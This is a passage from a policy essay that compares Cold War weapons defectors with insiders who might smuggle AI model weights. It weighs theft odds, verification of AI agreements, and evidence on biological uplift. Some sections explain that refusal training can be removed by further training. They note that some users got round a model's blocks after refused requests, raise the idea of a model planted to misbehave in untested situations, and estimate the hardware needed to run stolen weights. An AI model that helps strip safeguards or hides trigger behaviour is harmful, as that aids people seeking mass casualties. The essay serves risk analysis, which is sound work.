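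A closed state can also impose controls that a private company would find hard to introduce. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists measures for protecting research secrets at its two highest levels, such as isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. According to the study, these would reshape how a company works and might need government help. Biopreparat worked under many of these restrictions from the beginning. They did not stop a director from defecting, but they limited what he knew about the rest of the programme.

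China only partly fits the definition of a closed state. Its AI researchers publish papers, and DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release the weights of leading models, which anyone abroad can download. Carrying weights out would matter only for models that a developer or the government withholds, such as Alibaba's large Qwen3-Max, whose weights the company kept back in 2025 while releasing those of smaller models. A military or intelligence model would be a better parallel to the Soviet programme, because foreigners might not know it existed.

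The value of a withheld model also depends on how far it is ahead of the public ones. A foreign government would learn little from a model that is only slightly better. When the lead is large, the state has a strong reason to restrict access to a few people and watch them closely, so a defector is most likely to succeed in taking weights that are of little use to another government.

A defector might have an opportunity if a state's models advanced faster than its security. A project that grew quickly could put a very capable model on systems its engineers had built for ordinary research. The Soviet collapse created another kind of opening, because guards and scientists went unpaid and officials no longer knew which country they served. Outside such periods, it looks possible but unlikely that any one person could carry the weights out, mainly because obtaining them would be much harder than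 the journey.

### Weights compared with what earlier defectors brought

Model weights are a record that anyone can copy, like the documents that defectors have carried before. They are also a working product that the receiving government can test for itself, like Belenko's MiG-25.

| | Testimony | Documents | Know-how | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | What one person saw and remembers | What somebody wrote down and kept | The carrier's own part of the work | The whole finished model, but little about how to make the next one |
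| Decay | Memory fades, and news stops when he leaves | The text lasts, though the facts go out of date | Fades without practice | The file does not change, but newer models overtake it |
| Copying | Through interviews | Quick and exact | Slow, by working together | Quick and exact |
| Need for the carrier | Throughout the debriefing | Useful for explaining them | For as long as he teaches | Little once he has handed over the file |

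The biggest difference is that a weights file contains the combined result of a whole team's work, whereas neither Pasechnik nor Alibek could have carried the communal knowledge of the Soviet programme. A copy of the file can do everything the original can on suitable equipment. The file does not include the training data, the training code or the record of failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some, but not all, of the innovations behind them.

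Seniority therefore matters less. Kamel was useful because he had run the weapons programmes, whereas a junior employee with the right access could bring out weights without understanding how they were made. Such an employee would resemble Igor Gouzenko, the cipher clerk whose job gave him access to documents.

Although the file itself does not decay, a stolen model loses its advantage as developers learn to match it with less computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the computing power its makers used. Alibek's description of Soviet production was still worth a year of interviews three years after Pasechnik's defection, but a stolen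 model of that age would probably be of little use to engineers.

A government could also use the weights to check part of a defector's story. It could run the model and measure what it can do instead of relying on the defector's description. A test like this would have helped greatly with someone like Curveball. But running the model would not prove where it came from. A fraud could alter an open-weight model and present it as a secret one, so the government would have to compare it with public models. It would also have to ask the defector who trained it, when, and why, and would still be relying on testimony for those answers.

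The carrier also loses most of his bargaining power when he hands over the file. The Americans needed Alibek's goodwill for a year of questioning, but they would have needed someone carrying model weights only for a short time. Looking after him would not have given them control over any copies he had already given away.

### Leaving without the weights

An AI researcher who could not get the weights might still know how the developer trained its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Many can be explained in a conversation. The specialists who took part in the RAND study thought that even attackers with few resources could plausibly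 obtain them through people.

In the biological weapons cases, skilled scientists needed years of practice under experienced teachers. A new training technique, by contrast, may be a short idea that another good team can try immediately, because its members already have the general skills and the computers. Some of the work still depends on know-how, such as recognising early that a long training run is going wrong. But a developer slightly behind could gain a lot from one sentence about which approach worked and another about which wasted six months.

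The gain depends heavily on who receives the defector. If he goes to a country whose companies are already ahead, they may know most of his techniques, and he will be more useful for explaining what his old employer is doing. If he goes to a country with few advanced chips, developers there cannot use even the best methods at scale. The receiving developer also has to trust him enough to let him work on its systems, and after the Ding case an American company might hesitate.

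The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the information his task requires. The Soviet programme also used it, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that it caused problems when processes had to move from one institute to another. An AI developer that adopted it would probably lose some of the ideas that come from researchers talking to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly for that reason and partly to attract staff.

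### Defectors and agreements on AI

A defector could also reveal a project that his government denies having. This may be the most valuable thing he could offer if states ever agree to limit AI development, since a state could cheat by training a forbidden model at an undeclared site.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and others, lists ten ways to detect unauthorised AI training or data centres, including whistleblowers, satellite images, energy monitoring and inspections. An employee in a closed state would often have to defect to reach foreign inspectors, because any message he sent from home could expose him.

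Informants could reveal projects that technical checks would miss. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware which controls access to weights could help states prove how they use their declared models. It could not show that a state had no other models on other hardware. The British and Americans had this problem in 1990, when they could ask to visit only the Soviet sites they knew about. A defector from a hidden AI project could tell inspectors where it was, roughly how many chips it had and which organisation paid for its electricity. Inspectors could check these details against satellite pictures and purchase records, and they would need to, because any competent AI engineer could invent a plausible secret training run, as Curveball invented his laboratories.

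The parties to an agreement also could not count on a defector arriving in time. Biopreparat had existed for about fifteen years when Pasechnik became the first person to defect from it. If its staff averaged 15,000, there was one defection in about 225,000 years of work. A secret AI project with 1,000 employees would accumulate 5,000 years of work in five years, and at the same rate there would be about a 2% chance that any of them defected in that time.

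A rate based on one defection is very uncertain, and it is probably too low for AI. Most of Biopreparat's employees did not know what their work was for, and few could travel, whereas many AI researchers have studied abroad and would understand what they were building. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would be only about 20%. A small project could also finish much sooner than a weapons programme that needed factories.

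Governments can improve these odds by making it easier for insiders to come forward. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of how the US government might detect dangers from AI, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine employees who are worried about a powerful new system but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. They recommend regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, auditors based inside those companies, and hotlines answered by specialists. Their proposals are for American companies and officials, but Alibek's roundabout route to the US government suggests that foreigners have just as much trouble knowing whom to contact.

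An international agreement could give inspectors the right to interview researchers alone, preferably after taking them and their families abroad. A closed state would resist this more strongly than a visit to a data centre, because it can clean up a building before inspectors arrive but cannot be sure what a thousand employees will say.

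## Whether carried weights would reach people seeking mass casualties

If a defector gave another government a copy of an advanced model, the public would be in no obvious danger as long as that government kept it. The usual fear is that the file would end up with people who want to kill on a large scale. That would happen only if six premises were all true:

1. A state holds a model more capable than any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download.
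2. An insider leaves with a copy.
3. The copy spreads beyond its first recipient.
4. It reaches a group that wants to cause mass casualties.
5. The group can run it without safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests.
6. It helps the group materially more than open-weight models would.

### Is any state's model ahead?

Epoch AI, an American research group, rates models on an index that combines their scores on many tests. It reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

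The closed models at the top of the index belong to American companies, however, and a defector from a closed state would bring different ones. China is the closest example of such a state, and some of the models its companies withhold are no better than the ones they give away. Epoch scored Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers can use only through an online interface, at 149.1, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.6. The difference is within the margin of error, so a defector who carried the Qwen model out of China in late April would have brought foreigners little that they could not already download.

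Epoch can rate only models it has results for, so a secret military model would not appear in its figures. No government has publicly claimed to have a model that beats the companies' best. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the Soviet Union never acknowledged Biopreparat's weapons work either. But training a leading model takes a large data centre and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to disguise than the purpose of a vaccine laboratory.

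A stolen model with a typical lead over open models would not keep it for long either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. On cyber tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months. It might therefore be about half a year before anyone could download a model as capable as the stolen one.

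A state that had secretly pulled two or three years ahead would have far more to lose, but it would also guard the weights more closely.

### How a government could keep, test or destroy a copy

In 1976 Japan let American experts take Viktor Belenko's MiG-25 apart and then shipped it back to the Soviet Union in crates. A government that returned a drive of model weights, by contrast, could keep a complete copy, and the state that had lost them would have no way to check.

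The receiving government could store the drive in a guarded building, encrypt the file so that opening it takes two officials, and record every copy. But testing the model would require at least one more copy, because a computer must load the weights into its chips' memory to run them. The testers should use machines with no outside connection. They would have to consider that the other state might have planted the model, perhaps after training it to misbehave in situations the testers would not think to try.

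Testing would also require engineers to get the model working and specialists to judge its answers, and few governments employ enough of both. Many would want help from a company or an ally, as the British did when they brought in the Americans soon after Pasechnik arrived. Unlike a summary of Pasechnik's testimony, a copy of the weights file would give an ally the model itself, so it would be safer to invite the ally's experts to test the model on the receiving government's own machines.

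Each additional site increases the chance of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each site independently has a 1% chance of leaking a copy each year. The chance of at least one leak over five years is then about 5% with one site and about 40% with ten.

A leak could come from someone the government trusts. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory posted the anthrax letters of 2001, using anthrax the laboratory held for defensive purposes. He died before a trial, and a review by the American National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

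A government that decided to destroy the model could wipe or shred every drive in its records, but it could not prove that no other copy existed. Copying a file does not change the original, so nothing on the defector's drive would show whether he had made a second copy. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, can show that two files are identical, but not how many copies exist. Investigators could search the defector's belongings and question everyone he had met on the way, which would make a hidden copy less likely but not rule it out.

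The defector would also have a reason to keep a copy of the weights, to bargain with if his hosts lost interest in him, as Kamel's did. A government could reduce this temptation by promising him a home and a salary whether or not he had more to offer.

UNSCOM had a similar problem accounting for Iraq's missiles, but it could compare the number Iraq had bought with the remains, whereas there is no purchase record for copies of a file.

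Destroying the weights would also make it harder for the government to recognise the model if it turned up elsewhere. The government could keep the checksum, which would identify an exact copy, and a record of the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, which might help to identify an altered one. Neither would let anyone run the model. Most governments would probably keep the weights, though, to study a rival's best work for as long as it was useful.

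### Where weapons knowledge has gone

Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel all took their knowledge to governments or UN inspectors. A. Q. Khan's customers were also governments, and the foreigners who approached Alibek represented states, or said they did. This is to be expected of people who want money, safety or a career, because a state can usually offer more of all three than a terrorist group can.

The best-known exception involves two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed. Both had worked for Pakistan's atomic energy commission, and after retiring they helped run a charity in Afghanistan. In August 2001, weeks before the 11 September attacks, they met Osama bin Laden and discussed weapons of mass destruction with him. Pakistan detained and questioned them that autumn, then released them without trial. Their motives seem to have been religious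 and political more than financial, so a state's offer of better pay would not have deterred them.

As far as anyone knows, the meeting gave al-Qaeda very little. Neither man was a bomb designer, and al-Qaeda had no material for a nuclear bomb. A few days of conversation could not have taught it the skills of a weapons team. If the visitors had carried model weights, they could have handed over the complete file in an afternoon.

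Aum Shinrikyo had much longer to look for help. The cult opened a branch in Moscow in 1992, attracted thousands of Russian followers, cultivated senior officials and bought a large helicopter in Russia. One of its leaders later told a Japanese court that it had paid Oleg Lobov, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, for plans connected with chemical weapons. Lobov denied it, and nobody has publicly proved the claim. The cult's biological weapons work failed despite any help it got from Russia, which shows how hard such help was to use, but Aum may still have had willing suppliers.

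Vil Mirzayanov was one of the Russian chemists who told the press about a new nerve agent. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* recounts that the security ministry arrested him and held him for eleven days after he co-wrote a newspaper article in September 1992. The following March, the prime minister signed a secret decree that retroactively made his revelations a crime. Vladimir Uglev, who had helped design the weapons, came forward early in 1993. He feared that corrupt military officials would sell the formulae to other countries or terrorists, and he wanted Russia to declare the new agents and put them under international control before that happened.

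Mirzayanov could warn the public that the programme existed without supplying anyone with a weapon. A whistleblower at an AI project could do the same by describing the model. If he posted the weights to prove his story, however, he would make the model available to anyone, including groups he had never heard of. Even if he meant well, he could therefore do more harm than someone who sold the weights to a single buyer.

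### Sellers nobody has caught

These cases are a biased sample. A defector who reaches a friendly government may later give interviews and write a book, but someone who sells secrets to a terrorist group has strong reasons to stay silent, as does the group. The public learned about Mahmood and Majeed only because the Americans were investigating everyone who had dealt with bin Laden.

The bias could be large. Suppose historians know of ten carriers who went to states and one who went to a terrorist group, a terrorist share of 9%. If they learn of four in five state cases but only one in ten terrorist cases, the true numbers are about 12.5 and 10, and the true terrorist share is about 44%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rates of discovery.

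No terrorist group has carried out a biological attack with mass casualties. Successful sales should have had visible results, so this is a good reason to think that secret sellers have not delivered much. It is a weaker reason to think that there have been few of them, because buyers may have paid for know-how that they could not use. Buyers would have less of that problem with a weights file, so past failures are less reassuring about weights than about scientists.

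Yassif, Korol and Kane argue in an essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues) that the best way to stop non-state groups is to deny them materials, equipment and expertise. They think this is close to impossible with states, which have their own money and trained people. They quote an estimate that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups. Most surely never tried to get a weapon, but there are too many for governments to rely on watching each one. If a model can supply some of the expertise, a leaked copy makes denial less effective against these groups.

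### The hardware needed to run it

A group with the weights would still need accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. To get answers at a useful speed, it would have to fit all the weights into the accelerators' memory, with room for the calculations. The number of chips needed is the size of the weights plus that working space, divided by the memory of one chip and rounded up.

A one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model would need 1,200 gigabytes in total, assuming 20% extra for working space. Storing the parameters in half the space would cut this to 600 gigabytes.

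| Memory of one accelerator | Full file | File at half the size |
|---|---|---|
| 80 GB (Nvidia H100) | 15 | 8 |
| 141 GB (Nvidia H200) | 9 | 5 |
| 288 GB (Nvidia B300) | 5 | 3 |

Manufacturers commonly sell these chips in servers of eight, so the group would need one or two servers. Buying them new would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded that, but a few people with ordinary jobs probably could not. Renting would cost much less, but the rental company would have a record of its customer. A patient group could also accept slower answers from cheaper equipment, so the table is a guide to normal use, not a strict minimum. The group would also need at least one competent engineer, a much smaller requirement than a weapons team.

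Hardware is a real obstacle for a small group, but a large open-weight model needs similar equipment to a stolen one. The hardware requirement therefore gives the group no reason to prefer a stolen model to a free one.

### What happens to the safeguards

Some safeguards are filters that check requests and answers on the developer's own servers, so they would not come with the weights. Training a model to refuse does change the weights, but whoever holds the file can train it further, and the developer cannot stop them. Open-weight models have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that their safeguards are easy to bypass because no one controls access. A model that a state built for its own military might have no safeguards to begin with.

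A private copy would also free its users from being watched. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian news report based on The Guardian. One warning sign was that some users found ways around the restrictions after the system blocked their first requests. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments, so some of the cases may have been harmless. Anthropic could notice the pattern because people were using its service, and it could not have seen the same requests on a private server.

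A group that could run a stolen model could probably run it without effective safeguards. But it could run an open-weight model just as privately, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. The extra danger of a stolen model therefore has to come from its greater ability.

### The novice laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the developers' safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction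 on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, and so few people in either group finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. They estimated from pooled data that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly lowered the chance of success or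 more than doubled it.

The models had looked much stronger in written tests. One of the trial's researchers recalled, in a post published by METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI, that OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in the trial, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

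Many people took the result as support for the idea that know-how is the main barrier. A later study of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes this less certain. In one task, participants had to choose materials before doing the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) finished the task. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29).

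Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. This is a good reason not to treat the trial as a measure of current models, but it doesn't show how much better novices would do with them. The 29 may have been the most careful participants, and others might have failed at the lab work even with perfect advice. Finding out would take another laboratory trial with 2026 models, and no results from one have been published yet.

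### Larger gains on a computer

AI seems to help beginners more when the work needs no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems related to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

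The multiplier can give too strong an impression. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. This is a fair objection to any claim that AI turned them into experts. But the models scored better when working alone, which suggests that people could get more out of them with practice.

Specialists still disagree about how far this reduces the need for know-how. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest misuse of biology requires only basic laboratory skills, and that governments should not count on people lacking them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that only the United States and the Soviet Union had really succeeded in making biological weapons, and that even their success was limited. The two positions conflict less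 than they seem to, because Ouagrham-Gormley is talking about weapons that a state could use in war, while Jia and colleagues are talking about causing any harm at all.

### Who gains most from a better model

People with some training may benefit more from AI than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that they can ask more precise questions and are better at spotting bad answers, and that experts can use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said similarly in the report by Digi24 that AI amplifies existing expertise. Similarly, a visiting weapons scientist could do most for a state that already had competent staff.

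Anthropic's findings from 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic classes a model as CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and as CB-2 if it could do much of an expert's work towards new ones. In its published safety tests, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It considered the less capable Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

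Mythos 5 without safeguards is probably the closest public example of what a thief would get from a leading developer. The finding raises concern mainly about states and rich organisations. A small group without a laboratory would not be well resourced, and a better model would not give it a laboratory.

*CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, describes an earlier test with a similar result. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience planned a catastrophic attack on paper with the model's help. Expert graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and credible to carry out.

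These judgements rest on little experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that because the United States and Britain closed their weapons programmes decades ago, neither has a working expert who can settle what is feasible. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, and MCNAIR, a group that reviewed its decision on the later Mythos 5.1, encouraged it to commission independent risk assessments and new tests with outside partners. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help.

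Anthropic published its findings on Mythos 5 in June 2026. If open models are four to seven months behind, a similar model should be available to download between October 2026 and January 2027. A group that stole Mythos 5 in June would have gained a few months, and might have spent them learning to use it. But Epoch's average covers general ability, and the longer estimates concern cyber tasks. Nobody has published an equally clear measure of the lag in dangerous biology. The lag might be longer there, since developers of open models could choose to leave some material out of training, and it might grow if companies stopped releasing their best weights.

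More help also does not lead to a proportional increase in attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial result, in which AI made novices five times as successful, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an opinion about a trial that has not happened, but it reflects the many other things an attacker needs.

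### What portability changes

Comparing two hypothetical forms of the same model isolates the effect of portability. In one form, the weights work only on protected hardware in the building where the state trained them, while in the other they are an ordinary file. The probabilities in the table are illustrations, not estimates from data, and each one assumes that everything above it has happened.

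| Premise | Tied to its hardware | Ordinary file |
|---|---|---|
| The state's model is ahead of open ones | 30% | 30% |
| An insider leaves with it | 2% | 10% |
| It spreads beyond the first recipient | 5% | 30% |
| It reaches a group seeking mass casualties | 5% | 20% |
| The group can run it without safeguards | 50% | 50% |
| It adds materially to open models | 20% | 20% |
| All six | 1.5 in a million | 180 in a million |

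In this example, portability makes the outcome 120 times as likely, entirely because the model is easier to take, pass on and obtain. Portability does not make the model more capable or give the group a server or a laboratory. Even if theft, spread and delivery to the group were all certain, the probability of the outcome would be only 3%, because the state might not be ahead, the group might not be able to run the model, and the model might not add much.

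If a copy of the weights spreads, most of the danger probably comes from publication. Suppose that one in six copies that spread ends up online, where a determined group would almost certainly find it, and that the other five pass privately between governments or companies, each with a 4% chance of reaching such a group. The overall chance is then the 20% in the table, and publication accounts for five-sixths of it. Selling to a terrorist, the case people tend to picture, contributes much less unless secret sellers are severely undercounted.

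Multiplying six guesses can also make almost any danger look negligible. If every figure in the right-hand column were doubled, the total would rise from 0.018% to about 1.2%. The premises also affect one another. A state that had secretly moved years ahead would be much more likely to have a model that added something open models lacked. Raising that last figure from 20% to 80% would quadruple the total. Once an open model caught up, the same figure would fall to nearly zero, and a group that wanted the help could get it without a defector.
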